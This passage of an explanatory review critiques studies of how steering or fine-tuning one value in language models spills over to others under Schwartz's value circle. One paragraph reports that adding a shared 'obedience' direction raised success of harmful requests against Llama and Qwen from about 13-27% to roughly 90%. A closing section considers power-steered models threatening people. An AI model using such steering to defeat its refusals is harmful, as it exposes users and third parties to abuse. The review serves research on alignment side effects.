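| Stimulation suppressed | +0.253 | +0.081 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Hedonism suppressed | +0.069 | +0.091 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| Security reinforced | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.101 | 0.121 |

The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning achieves higher gains with modest increases in coupling, while DPO reaches comparable or higher gains with much larger increases. The averages give this only limited support. For stimulation, supervised fine-tuning had a clearly higher gain than DPO but the same coupling. For power, only DPO worked, so the difference in coupling is between a successful intervention and a failed one. Both methods lowered security when they were supposed to raise it.

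For power and security, nVAT was about 0.02 higher under DPO, about the size of the variation Chen and Shen found when they resampled scenes in the prompting tests. Their strongest argument that the difference is stable comes from varying how far DPO let the model drift. Across a 50-fold range of that setting, average nVAT stayed between 0.127 and 0.135. But the average gain in those runs was only about 0.015, so the model had hardly changed in the intended way.

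Supervised fine-tuning also worked better than DPO in Nie and colleagues' tests on Reddit posts, though they used different models and training text. Neither study measured the direction of spillover under the two methods, so a developer would have little basis for choosing between them to protect the other values.

### Whether the couplings form a circle

Chen and Shen say their measure recovers Schwartz's circle from the couplings alone. They plot each value's tax at its position on the circle and find that the high taxes lie next to each other. The highest are often those of conformity, tradition and security, which all belong to Schwartz's conservation group.

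If the ten values were equally spaced on the circle and their couplings followed the cosine, they would all have the same tax, because each would have two close neighbours, one direct opposite and the rest in between. The cluster of high taxes in one region doesn't fit that prediction, and shows that some values are more strongly coupled than others. The cluster can't be used to work out the order of the values, because Chen and Shen took the values' positions from the theory before plotting the taxes. Three values chosen at random from the ten would also be next to each other on the circle about one time in 12.

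Some of their other results are hard to reconcile with the claim. They report that strong couplings often join distant parts of the circle, and that couplings can be positive or negative. Couplings between distant values would support the circle if negative and count against it if positive. They don't report how the sign varies with distance.

A researcher could use a permutation test on the data to properly compare the 45 couplings between different values with the predicted cosines. Chen and Shen have released their data and code, so others could also calculate the average shifts and build a signed transfer matrix for Qwen3-4B.

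One of Chen and Shen's examples suggests that such a matrix might not always match the circle's predictions. At a crowded health fair, a model at first guided families to the services and offered to watch their children. When prompted to suppress power, it avoided directing anyone and left the families to manage on their own. According to the circle, lowering power should raise benevolence, but the model became less helpful. Chen and Shen selected the example for its large change, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, helping people at a busy event often means taking charge, so a model trained not to take charge may also stop helping.

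## Steering vectors and their effect on the other values

The fine-tuning studies don't show whether the other values shift in the directions the circle predicts. Steering vectors make this easier to test, because a researcher can build one for every value with the same procedure and measure how it affects all the others. Abootorabi and colleagues did this for 20 values with seven steering methods. Their main models were the base versions of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each method, they checked whether the 20 vectors form a circle inside the model and whether steering with them changes the model's choices in the same pattern.

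The vectors depend on the contrast between an answer that expresses the value and a neutral one. The researchers inspected 100 of the machine-written neutral answers and judged 89% valid. Most of the faulty ones either expressed the target value or differed too little from the value-expressing answer. Such errors should weaken every method, so they can't easily explain differences between methods.

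### Vectors averaged from activations

Four activation-based methods (Abootorabi and colleagues call them "distribution-driven") build the vector from the model's activations as it processes the two kinds of answer. The simplest, contrastive activation addition (CAA), subtracts the average activation for one kind of answer from the average for the other, as in the earlier example of a vector for power. The researcher scales the difference to a length of 1, multiplies it by the chosen strength, and adds the result to the activations at the point where the model gives its answer.

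The other three vary this procedure:

- Sparse activation steering (SAS) translates the activations into the features of a sparse autoencoder and takes the difference there. It removes features that both kinds of answer share, and translates the result back into activations.
- SphericalSteer uses the same averaged direction as CAA, but rotates the activations toward it instead of adding it, so their overall size stays the same.
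- ODESteer fits a classifier that separates the two kinds of answer. It then moves the activations in small steps, each in the direction that most raises the classifier's score.

### Vectors optimised to change the output

The remaining three methods, which the researchers call behaviour-centric, start from the answer the model gives. They are "output-based". In optimization steering (OPT), the researcher adds a trial vector *v* to the activations and computes how probable each answer becomes. She then adjusts *v* repeatedly to reduce

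loss(*v*) = −Σ log *P*(value-expressing answer) − Σ log(1 − *P*(neutral answer))

where *P* is the probability with *v* in place. The first sum falls as the value-expressing answers become more likely, and the second falls as the neutral answers become less likely.

Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO) replaces this loss with one like DPO's. During training it flips the sign of the vector at random, so that adding the vector pushes the model toward the value and subtracting it pushes the model away. COLD-Steer calculates how one very small training step toward the value-expressing answers would change the activations, then adds a scaled version of that change instead of a trained vector.

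SphericalSteer and ODESteer have no fixed vector to compare with the others, so the researchers used the average change each method makes to the activations as its vector. This average equals the learned vector for OPT and BiPO but loses some information for SphericalSteer and ODESteer, so using it probably doesn't favour the activation-based methods.

### How closely the vectors follow the circle

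In the table, "match" is the rank correlation between the similarity of each pair of vectors and the cosine that the circle predicts. "Gain" is the average increase, in percentage points, in how often the model chooses the answer expressing the target value.

| Method | Type | Match, Qwen | Gain, Qwen | Match, Llama | Gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activation-based | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
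| CAA | Activation-based | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Activation-based | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | Activation-based | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | Output-based | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | Output-based | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | Output-based | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| Unsteered activations | None | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

On Qwen, OPT and SphericalSteer raised the target by similar amounts (9.6 and 9.4 points) with very different vectors, and OPT's vectors barely matched the circle. The vectors from all three output-based methods matched the circle less well than the model's unsteered activations did, so these methods seem to lose some of the structure the model already has. On Llama, the gains are not comparable, since CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer gained about 18 to 20 points and the other four methods gained 6 to 8.

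The results support averaging more clearly than they support the four activation-based methods as a group. SphericalSteer starts from CAA's direction, and SAS averages the same contrast in different coordinates, so their high scores don't independently confirm CAA's. ODESteer, which relies on a classifier, did only slightly better than the unsteered activations. Its score also varied with the wording of the items, rising to 0.43 on Qwen when the researchers paraphrased them.

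The choice of layer may also have helped averaging. The researchers steered at the layer where the activations for the two kinds of answer were easiest to separate. That layer suits averaging, but an optimised vector might work better at another. Abootorabi and colleagues note that earlier work reported better steering from output-based methods than from averaging, but they didn't see this advantage in their own gains.

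A correlation of 0.51 means that the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how the pairs rank. Data from people may not fit much better. *Value Faces* (2026) analyses which values people express together in conversations. The correlation between values averaged 0.26 for neighbours and −0.17 for opposites, and these correlations had a rank correlation of −0.54 with distance on the circle. The comparison is rough because conversations and steering vectors are very different kinds of data, but it suggests that 0.51 is a fairly good fit. It still doesn't establish that the values form a ring, because two clusters of values could score about as high.

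Arguments that express several values account for part of the match with the circle. When the researchers favoured arguments tagged for a single value, SAS's correlation on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and CAA's from 0.46 to 0.33. On Llama, CAA's fell less, from 0.50 to 0.43. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the different mix of arguments, noting that the unsteered activations also matched the circle less well (0.12 on Qwen, down from 0.22). But arguments that express several values would inflate the match for unsteered activations too, so both would fall if such arguments had inflated the original scores. Using only arguments tagged for a single value might lower the scores further. The output-based methods all scored 0.07 or below.

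### Model size and instruction tuning

Within a model family, the CAA vectors of larger models matched the circle better. In the Qwen3.5 family, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the model with 0.8 billion weights to 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 in those with 2, 4 and 9 billion. In Gemma 3 it rose from 0.13 at 1 billion to 0.41 at 12 billion. The rise was smaller in Qwen2.5, from 0.24 at 7 billion to 0.33 at 32 billion. The unsteered activations of the Qwen3.5 models matched the circle only slightly and unevenly better as size increased, so they do not fully explain the trend.

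Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights scored 0.38, less than Qwen3.5 with 4 billion, so size isn't the only influence. The largest model in the comparison had 32 billion weights, so the trend may not continue in the much larger models that companies sell. The researchers compared models of different sizes mainly by their vectors, and did not report whether spillover becomes more circular as models grow.

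Abootorabi and colleagues also conclude that newer model families usually match the circle better. In their comparison of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the match improves from 0.20 for Falcon to 0.32 for Mistral, 0.37 for Llama 3.1 and 0.46 for Qwen3.5. But when they compare steering methods, they report 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B with the same method, and they don't explain the difference. The higher figure is probably more reliable, because it stayed between 0.49 and 0.53 when they used new or paraphrased items. If it is right, Llama 3.1, from 2024, matches the circle better than Qwen3.5, from 2026, and the ranking no longer supports their conclusion. The 0.13 discrepancy is also larger than some of the differences they interpret, such as the 0.05 rise from the 4-billion to the 9-billion Qwen3.5 model.

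Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, weakened the match. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS, from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA, from 0.40 to 0.20 for SphericalSteer, and from 0.22 to 0.13 for the unsteered activations. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves a model's representation of values away from the human structure. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only one model, and an instruction-tuned model may also process a two-option question differently from a base model.

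The drop matters because most people use instruction-tuned models. The researchers measured spillover only in the base versions of Qwen and Llama, so a developer who steers a chatbot can't assume its other values will shift in the same way.

### How steering changed the other values

The researchers built a transfer matrix for each method on both base models. The models only chose between two answers, so the results may not carry over to longer conversations, in which a steered model has to write its own responses.

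Spillover from the activation-based methods tended to decline with distance from the target. Their BMD scores, which measure how consistently spillover declines, ranged from 0.33 (ODESteer) to 0.83 on Qwen and from 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. A score of 0.99 means that the average change fell at almost every step from the target's neighbours to its opposite, which would be very unlikely by chance.

The output-based methods had BMD scores between 0.08 and 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama. Their scores were near zero on TWTM, which accounts for the size of the changes. Chance could easily produce either ODESteer's BMD of 0.33 or OPT's 0.08 on Qwen.

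Abootorabi and colleagues take the negative scores on Llama to mean that output-based steering systematically helps opposing values more than neighbouring ones. The evidence for this is weak. Very small differences in the wrong order are enough to make BMD negative, and the TWTM scores near zero suggest that the differences had little overall effect. The three methods also share the same test questions, so one peculiarity in the questions could make all three scores negative. On Qwen, the same methods scored slightly above zero.

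Weak steering doesn't fully explain the difference between the two types of method on Llama. ODESteer gained only 6.6 points on the target there, about as much as the output-based methods, yet its BMD was at least 0.43. This is weak evidence that how a researcher builds the vector affects the pattern of spillover, not just its strength.

### Whether the opposing values fell

The researchers say that when vectors match the circle well, steering toward one value strengthens compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. Their scores, TWTM and BMD, don't establish the suppression, because both use centred changes. The scores show that opposing values did worse than neighbouring ones, but not whether a model steered toward power chose the benevolent answer less often than before.

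This matters in practice because SAS raised the target on Llama by almost 20 percentage points. The centred matrix could look equally circular if the neighbours also rose by 12 points and the opposing values by 4, or if the neighbours rose by 4 and the opposing values fell by 4. In the first case, benevolence would have risen too, so the developer in the negotiator example would have nothing to repair, but in the second her model would have become less benevolent. The raw changes would distinguish the two cases, and others could calculate them using the code and data the researchers have released.

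### Why an optimised vector can miss the pattern

An output-based method rewards any vector that makes the model choose the right answer. Abootorabi and colleagues argue that the vector therefore need not match how the model represents the value. An averaged vector is more constrained because it must follow the difference between the model's activations for the two kinds of answer.

As a simplified example of how this affects spillover, suppose that two features of the activations determine the model's choices. The first, *x*, represents getting ahead of other people, and the second, *y*, represents support for whatever proposal the question is about. The model's leaning toward the answer that expresses power is *x* + *y*, and its leaning toward the answer that expresses benevolence is *y* − *x*.

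Most value-expressing answers support a proposal, so answers that express power might be one unit higher than neutral answers on both *x* and *y*. The table compares an averaged vector, which adds both differences, with two vectors an optimiser might find.

| Vector | Change in *x* | Change in *y* | Power | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Optimised, first solution | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
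| Optimised, second solution | +2 | 0 | +2 | −2 |

All three vectors raise power by the same amount, so the target gain doesn't distinguish them. The averaged vector makes the model favour power over benevolence. Benevolence itself stays the same, but centring would make it appear to fall. The first optimised vector only makes the model more willing to support proposals, so it would raise all 20 values equally, and no spillover would be visible after centring. The second optimised vector would produce stronger circular spillover than the averaged vector.

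A real model has thousands of activation values at each layer, so an optimiser has far more possible solutions. Two optimised vectors for neighbouring values could point in unrelated directions and still both work. The optimiser could also find a vector that raises power and leaves the other values alone, which would suit a developer who wants a precise edit. A TWTM near zero could mean that only power rose, that all the values rose equally, or that the values shifted a lot but in no pattern. Abootorabi and colleagues describe the output-based methods as shifting related values unpredictably, but the centred scores alone can't rule out the other two explanations.

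A learned preference for human prose is unlikely to explain the results. An optimiser could have learned this shortcut because the neutral answers were machine-written, and they were also slightly longer (27 tokens, or pieces of words, on average, compared with 22). But when a model paraphrased both answers, the output-based vectors' correlations with the circle were still between about −0.07 and 0.03. If human style had been the main obstacle, paraphrasing should have improved these correlations. Paraphrasing would not, however, have removed the difference between supporting a proposal and objecting to it.

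### Whether circular vectors predict circular spillover

A developer could check the vectors and skip the transfer matrix if vectors that match the circle reliably produced circular spillover. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, TWTM had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the vectors' match to the circle and 0.78 with the gain on the target. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the match is the better predictor.

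With 14 observations, a difference of 0.06 is too small to support that conclusion. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.95 for the first correlation and 0.43 to 0.93 for the second. The two predictors are also hard to separate, because methods with circular vectors tended to steer more strongly. In the paper's results, the rank correlation between match and gain is 0.82.

The correlation between match and TWTM falls to about 0.56 when gain is held constant, while the correlation between gain and TWTM falls to about 0.29 when match is held constant. This suggests that match is more closely related to transfer than gain is. The researchers' other measure of transfer, which uses Schwartz's groups and ignores the size of the changes, also favours match, whose correlation is 0.18 higher than that of gain. But the 14 observations come from seven related methods and two models.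 Averaging methods score higher than output-based methods on both match and transfer, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the two types of method. A proper test would need many vectors built by the same method that differ in how well they match the circle.

### Value directions with and without a prompt

The vectors in these tests come from arguments written by people and another model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026; Han also led the *Value Portrait* study) uses vectors built from text that models wrote themselves. It compares the values a model expresses when a prompt tells it to hold a value with those it expresses without such a prompt, so it is relevant to the earlier doubt about whether a prompted model is only playing a role.

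The researchers collected 26,334 real user questions related to Schwartz's 10 values and gave them to instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered without any instruction about values, and again with an instruction to prioritise one value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the researchers then subtracted the average activations of the answers that didn't express it from the average activations of the answers that did. This gave two vectors per value, which they call the intrinsic vector (from answers without the instruction) and the prompted vector (from answers with it).

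They then split each pair of vectors into two perpendicular directions, a shared direction along which both vectors are strong and a difference direction that captures the contrast between them. In Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variation among the ten shared directions, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions of equal length. When plotted in those two dimensions, the values formed clusters that fit Schwartz's higher-order groups. The difference directions did not form such clusters, and two dimensions accounted for notably less of their variation.

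Most of the variation therefore lies in a plane, but it is less certain whether the values form the circle in that plane. Han and colleagues measured the fit to the circle by Procrustes matching and reported it as *R*², which is one minus the misfit. The table compares the fit of the ten shared directions with the average fit of random directions and of the model's own map with shuffled labels.

| Model | Shared directions | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
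|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

Two of the three models hardly beat random directions. All three clearly beat the average shuffle, and Han and colleagues call this alignment statistically significant. But beating the average shuffle is not enough for significance. For ten points spread about evenly over a plane, the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the real labels is roughly

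1 − (1 − e^(−9*R*²))²

This approximation gives an average *R*² of 0.167 for shuffled labels, very close to the averages in the table, so it seems to suit these data. It implies that about 14% of shuffles would fit at least as well as the real labels for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 20% would do so for each of the other two models, so none of these results is significant at the usual 5% level.

The fit is much higher for the four higher-order groups, at 0.60 to 0.71, but shuffled labels reach 0.46 to 0.56, and four groups would fall into a perfect order by chance one time in three. The study therefore gives modest support for the circle in instruction-tuned models. This agrees with the weaker match that Abootorabi's group found after instruction tuning.

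The evidence that prompted and unprompted answers partly share the same directions is stronger, because the researchers tested it by steering. On the English version of Schwartz's questionnaire, the intrinsic vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's target scores by an average of 1.86 points, and the prompted vectors raised them by 2.44. When the researchers removed the part of each intrinsic vector that points along the prompted one, the average increase fell to 0.23. The prompted vectors still raised scores by 1.31 without the intrinsic part. Almost all of the intrinsic vectors' effect therefore comes from what they share with the prompted vectors, which also contain something else that raises the scores.

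Much of that extra part appears to be obedience. Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one left a similar direction for all 10 values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. The researchers gave models harmful requests with system prompts urging them to comply, then added the average of these directions to the models. A request counted as successful if any of nine such prompts worked. On one set of 520 requests, the success rate rose from 13% to about 96% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27% to 89% in Qwen2.5-7B.

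A developer who builds a steering vector for power from a model's prompted answers may make the model more compliant as well as more domineering. A transfer matrix that covers only Schwartz's values would not show the increase in compliance. The developer could reduce this risk by building the vector from unprompted answers, but the vector would then have a somewhat weaker effect on power.

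## Spillover that does not follow the circle

Some results do not follow Schwartz's circle. Output-based steering vectors did not preserve the order of values around it, and Chen and Shen found that conservation values shifted along with other values more than most did. These departures may be noise, but they could also follow another pattern. A model may link values in ways Schwartz's theory doesn't predict, its values may vary along fewer or different dimensions, or steering may raise all of them.

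### Links peculiar to a model

*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a causal graph for each of two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. An arrow from one value to another means that changing the first changes the second. The graphs cover 17 scales from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires adapted for language models. Achievement is one of Schwartz's values, but most of the other scales, such as resilience, social cynicism and anxiety disorder, are not.

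To get many different sets of answers from the same model, the researchers gave it roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, while amplifying one feature of a sparse autoencoder 100-fold. They chose the 25 features that responded most to the words "your values". When asked a question about achievement, whether to continue until everything is perfect, the model first answered yes. With one of these features amplified, it answered no because perfectionism may lead to disappointment. Combining 100 roles and an empty one with the 25 features gave 2,525 sets of scores for each model.

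The Peter-Clark algorithm turned these scores into a graph. It starts by linking every pair of values, then removes a link if the two values are unrelated among runs with similar scores on some set of other values. For example, if resilience and achievement rise together only because both depend on positive coping, they will be unrelated among runs with the same coping score, so the algorithm removes their link. It works out the direction of some links from groups of three values. If two unrelated values are both linked to a third, and become related among runs with the same score on the third, both links must point to the third.

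The standard form of the algorithm assumes that nothing outside the graph affects two of the values at once. This assumption is doubtful here, because every role and feature is an outside influence. Telling a model that it is a maintenance engineer might make it more theoretical and less sociable even if neither value affects the other. It is therefore safer to read the arrows as showing which values change together than as showing which values cause others to change.

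Kang and colleagues tested the graphs on new questions and 25 new roles. Whenever a role or feature changed the score on one value, they checked whether the other scores changed too. They compared each model's graph with a reference graph meant to represent human understanding of values. The table shows how often a value changed when the graph predicted a change, followed by how often it changed when the graph predicted none.

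| Steering | Model's own graph | Reference graph |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 0.69 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.49 / 0.55 |

In three of the four tests, the models' own graphs predicted side effects only weakly. The values they predicted would change did so just 6 to 13 percentage points more often than the rest. The gap was 28 points in the fourth test, on Llama's features, but that test apparently used the same 25 features as the training data, so it doesn't show that the graph could predict the effects of a new feature.

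In every test, the values that the reference graph marked as affected changed less often than the others, so the graph did worse than guessing. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structure differs markedly from that of humans, but the graph wasn't based on measurements of people. GPT-4o wrote it, with instructions to use Schwartz's theory and common sense and to include as many links as possible. Schwartz's theory has no causal links and doesn't cover most of the 17 scales, so the test shows only that GPT-4o's guesses were poor.

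The test also ignores the direction of each change. If steering toward achievement lowered empathy, as the circle would suggest, the test would count that the same as a rise. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the circle. To show that a link is peculiar to a model, researchers would have to find the same link when they steer that model by another method, but Kang and colleagues pooled the roles and features instead of building a graph from each.

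### Leakage when researchers edit neurons

*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured spillover among Schwartz's 10 values. Its method, NeVA, trains a classifier to recognise a value from the model's activations. It then selects the roughly 3% of middle-layer neurons whose output points most strongly along or against the classifier's direction, and strengthens or weakens them as the model writes. The paper compared NeVA with ConVA, an earlier method that uses the classifier's direction as a steering vector.

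They use "leakage" for an unintended rise in a value, and measure it against the rise that the same value shows when it is the target:

leakage from A to B = rise in B when steering toward A / rise in B when steering toward B

On Llama-3-8B, leakage averaged 0.67 for ConVA and 0.40 for NeVA over all 90 pairs. Leakage counts falls as zero, so it can't show whether opposing values fell. If the 10 values were equally spaced, all targets rose equally and spillover followed the cosine, only four of the other nine values would rise, and leakage would average about 0.25. Both methods therefore seem to have raised other values more than expected from the circle.

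However, weak steering inflates these ratios. ConVA hardly raised power or conformity when they were the targets, so even a small unintended rise in either would produce a large ratio. Part of NeVA's advantage over ConVA may therefore come from stronger effects on the target value rather than smaller side effects. For example, steering toward achievement raised the share of answers favouring it from 6% to 28% with ConVA and to 52% with NeVA. If steering toward another value raised achievement by 11 points, the leakage would be 0.50 for ConVA but 0.24 for NeVA.

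ConVA's leakage spread across the higher-order groups, while most of NeVA's stayed within the target value's own group, as expected if compatible values rise together. This comparison is informative because it does not depend on the total amount of leakage.

The scoring method may be one reason so many values rose. The questions ask whether someone should, for example, attend a celebrity chef's cooking class instead of a community workshop. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each answer favoured the value, and was told to say no if the answer weighed both sides. On the cooking question, the model edited with NeVA recommended the class, while the other methods produced a list of considerations. A model that had only become more willing to take sides could therefore score higher on all 10 values, even if the values were unrelated.

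### Five factors instead of a circle

The studies discussed so far began with a list of values. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead derived their list from text written by language models. They used other models to name the values in the text, then removed near-duplicates, which left 123 values, including empathy, boldness and logic.

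They then combined 33 models with 21 prompts: Rozen and colleagues' 20 value anchors and a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant. They treated each of the 693 combinations as one respondent and asked it for advice on 123 dilemmas. A language model scored the advice on every value. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds a few dimensions that explain much of the variation in the scores, and settled on five factors. The table shows the correlations between these factors.

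| Factor and examples | Social responsibility | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Self-competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility: equity, empathy | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Risk-taking: challenge, adventure | −0.10 | 1.00 | −0.55 | 0.28 | −0.15 |
| Rule-following: order, prudence | 0.31 | −0.55 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Self-competence: confidence, achievement | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
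| Rationality: objectivity, logic | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Risk-taking conflicts with rule-following, much as openness to change conflicts with conservation on Schwartz's circle. The circle's other conflict, between self-enhancement and self-transcendence, seems to be missing, because self-competence correlates slightly positively with social responsibility. But self-competence is milder than self-enhancement. Its strongest components are confidence, impact and proactivity, and a model can give confident advice without caring about dominance or wealth.

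The correlations also appear to come from uncentred scores. If the five factors vary equally, centring changes the correlation between self-competence and social responsibility from +0.16 to about −0.41. Any two of five unrelated scores would have a correlation of −0.25 after centring, so some conflict remains, though only in relative terms. Much of the apparent disagreement with Schwartz could therefore come from not centring the scores.

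Ye and colleagues compared their factors with Schwartz's values using confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a grouping chosen in advance reproduces the relations in the data.

| Measure of fit | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's 10 values | Five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Goodness of fit index (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
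| RMSEA, a measure of error (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The five factors did better on the first two measures and slightly worse on the third. None of the groupings fits well, since all fall below the comparative fit index of 0.90 that researchers usually want. The comparison also favours the five factors because they were derived from one half of the data and tested on the other half. The researchers removed some values to make the factors clearer. For Schwartz's groupings, a program assigned each of the 123 values to the category closest in meaning, though some values, such as "efficiency", have no obvious place there.

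Testing whether values form separate groups does not test whether they form a circle. When Ye and colleagues fitted Browne's circular model to their five factors, they found a circle, with risk-taking and rule-following on opposite sides. This only weakly supports Schwartz's model, because five factors can be arranged around a circle in only 12 distinct orders. Still, the study does not present its factors as an alternative to a circular structure.

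Of all the factors, rationality has the least obvious place in Schwartz's original theory. It resembles universalism–objectivity, the value that researchers placed on the circle by judgment. Rationality's correlation of 0.40 with social responsibility somewhat supports that placement.

The data also mix the effects of the anchors with differences between models. A small, old model might score low on rationality with any prompt, so the published factors may largely describe how models differ. Subtracting each model's scores as a plain assistant from its anchored scores would give 660 sets of changes caused by the prompts, and factors computed from those changes would describe spillover.

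### A rise in every value

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* that ordinary steering vectors raise all values together. Using climate change questions from StackExchange, they studied four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics toward future generations. They built each vector by averaging, as in CAA, but contrasted a prompt describing a persona who holds the value with a neutral prompt.

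Pan and colleagues report that the vectors overlap heavily, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. The full results show a wider range in Llama-3.2-3B, the model in the main experiment, where the six cosines run from 0.54 to 0.87 and average 0.69. They attribute the overlap to a shared tendency to "be opinionated", so steering toward any one value would push the model toward all of them.

They tested this on 200 questions. For each value, another language model compared the steered answer with the unsteered one and judged which emphasized that value more. Ties count as half, so a score of 50% means no overall change. Steering raised the target value's score to 55.2%, while the other three values averaged 49.4%. The researchers call the difference of 5.8 percentage points the net steering effect, and treat its small size as a sign of substantial spillover.

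The figures are better evidence of weak steering than of leakage. If the effects on the answers had been proportional to the cosines, a gain of 5.2 points on the target would have come with a gain of about 3.6 points on the other values, raising their score to 53.6%, but they stayed at about 50%. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the target scored 50.2% and the others 48.9%, so the steering had almost no effect on any of them. A method would have a net effect near zero if it raised every value equally, but also if it did nothing.

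An average near 50% could also result from circular spillover, because rises in compatible values would cancel out falls in opposing ones. The net steering effect is therefore not enough to tell whether an edit is precise or moves the other values a lot in different directions.

In a trial with 20 questions on the 3B model, the other values also scored high, but this probably reflects something about the small sample or the comparison answers rather than leakage from the steering. The researchers tried five strengths of steering, and the other values scored between 62.7% and 64.8%. Leakage should fade as the steering gets weaker, but the average for the other values stayed almost flat as the strength tripled, while the target's score rose from 62.5% to 74.4%. At the strength used in the main experiment, the other values scored 63.7% in this trial and 49.4% in the larger one.

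Persona prompts that mostly lowered the other values produced vectors that all point in similar directions, which is the best reason to doubt that overlapping vectors mean a rise in every value. In another test with 20 questions, the researchers prompted a model with each persona, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 10. The persona's own value rose by an average of 2.2 points, and the other values fell by an average of 0.3. The only large rise in another value was in concern for future generations under the social-justice persona (+0.9), and those two values are close in meaning.

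The shared part of the vectors may come from adopting any persona. Han and colleagues found a similar shared part in vectors built from prompted answers and linked it to obedience. A shared direction is also compatible with the circle, because centring the vectors, as Abootorabi and colleagues did, would remove it and leave any circular order among the remaining differences.

Pan and colleagues correct for spillover by adding enough of the other values' vectors that the combined vector has no component along them. This raised the target value's score only slightly, to 56.8%, but lowered the other values' scores to 42.9%.

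### One experiment for all the patterns

A researcher could look for all these patterns in the raw transfer matrix for the 20 values by splitting each spillover entry into five parts:

change in B when steering toward A = *m* + *a*(A) + *b*(B) + *c* cos(*θ*(A) − *θ*(B)) + *e*(A, B)

Here *m* is the general rise, *a*(A) is the extra effect of steering vector A on all values, and *b*(B) is how easily value B rises. The strength of the circular pattern is *c*, and *e*(A, B) is whatever remains. The researcher chooses *m*, *a*, *b* and *c* to make the remainders as small as possible overall.

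If steering raised the scores for all values, *m* would be large. With *m* at 6 percentage points and *c* at 4, a close neighbour of the target would gain almost 10 points and the opposing value would gain 2. Control questions for general agreeableness would help to show whether *m* reflects values at all. The researcher should also repeat the test at several strengths and with the vector subtracted instead of added. A real effect of the vector should shrink toward zero at low strengths and, at moderate ones, roughly reverse when the vector is subtracted. If the steering merely damages the model, the scores should move the same way whether the vector is added or subtracted.

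To check for fewer or different dimensions, the researcher would remove *m*, *a* and *b* and count how many independent patterns reproduce the rest of the matrix. The circle needs exactly two, because

cos(*θ*(A) − *θ*(B)) = cos *θ*(A) cos *θ*(B) + sin *θ*(A) sin *θ*(B)

One pattern would be enough to describe two opposing groups of values, while five unrelated groups would require four. The order of values within each group would also matter, because the circle predicts that values near a border between groups respond partly like those across it.

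Links between values that are specific to one model would appear in the remainder, *e*(A, B). To separate them from noise, which would not repeat, the researcher would measure the matrix again with new questions and a second steering method, then correlate the two sets of remainders. Remainders that repeat in only one model would point to links specific to that model, while those that repeat in every model would suggest that the assumed spacing or order of the circle is wrong. The circle predicts the same change in both directions, so a one-way arrow like those in Kang and colleagues' graphs would make *e*(A, B) differ from *e*(B, A).

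## Steering toward power and achievement, and harmful behaviour

Power and achievement are opposite benevolence and universalism on the value circle, so a developer who raises either should expect the model to show less concern for others, even if she only wanted a more ambitious assistant. GPT-4o's universalism score fell when it was prompted to value power. But a lower universalism score doesn't necessarily mean the model will do anything harmful, so researchers also have to test its behaviour.

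### Two routes from power to harm

Suppose the developer's negotiator model threatens to ruin the other side's reputation. Steering toward power could produce the threat by a direct route, making the model favour threats because they bring control over an opponent. It could also do so by a restraint route, lowering the model's benevolence so that concern for the opponent no longer keeps it from threatening him.

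The direct route should lead to harm only where the harmful act brings control, status or wealth, while the restraint route should also lead to harm where no power is at stake, for example in a dismissive reply to someone who is grieving. If the harm comes from lost restraint, the developer can try to restore benevolence and keep the gain in power, but this may not be enough if the harm comes directly from power.

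If the two effects simply add up, a researcher can separate them:

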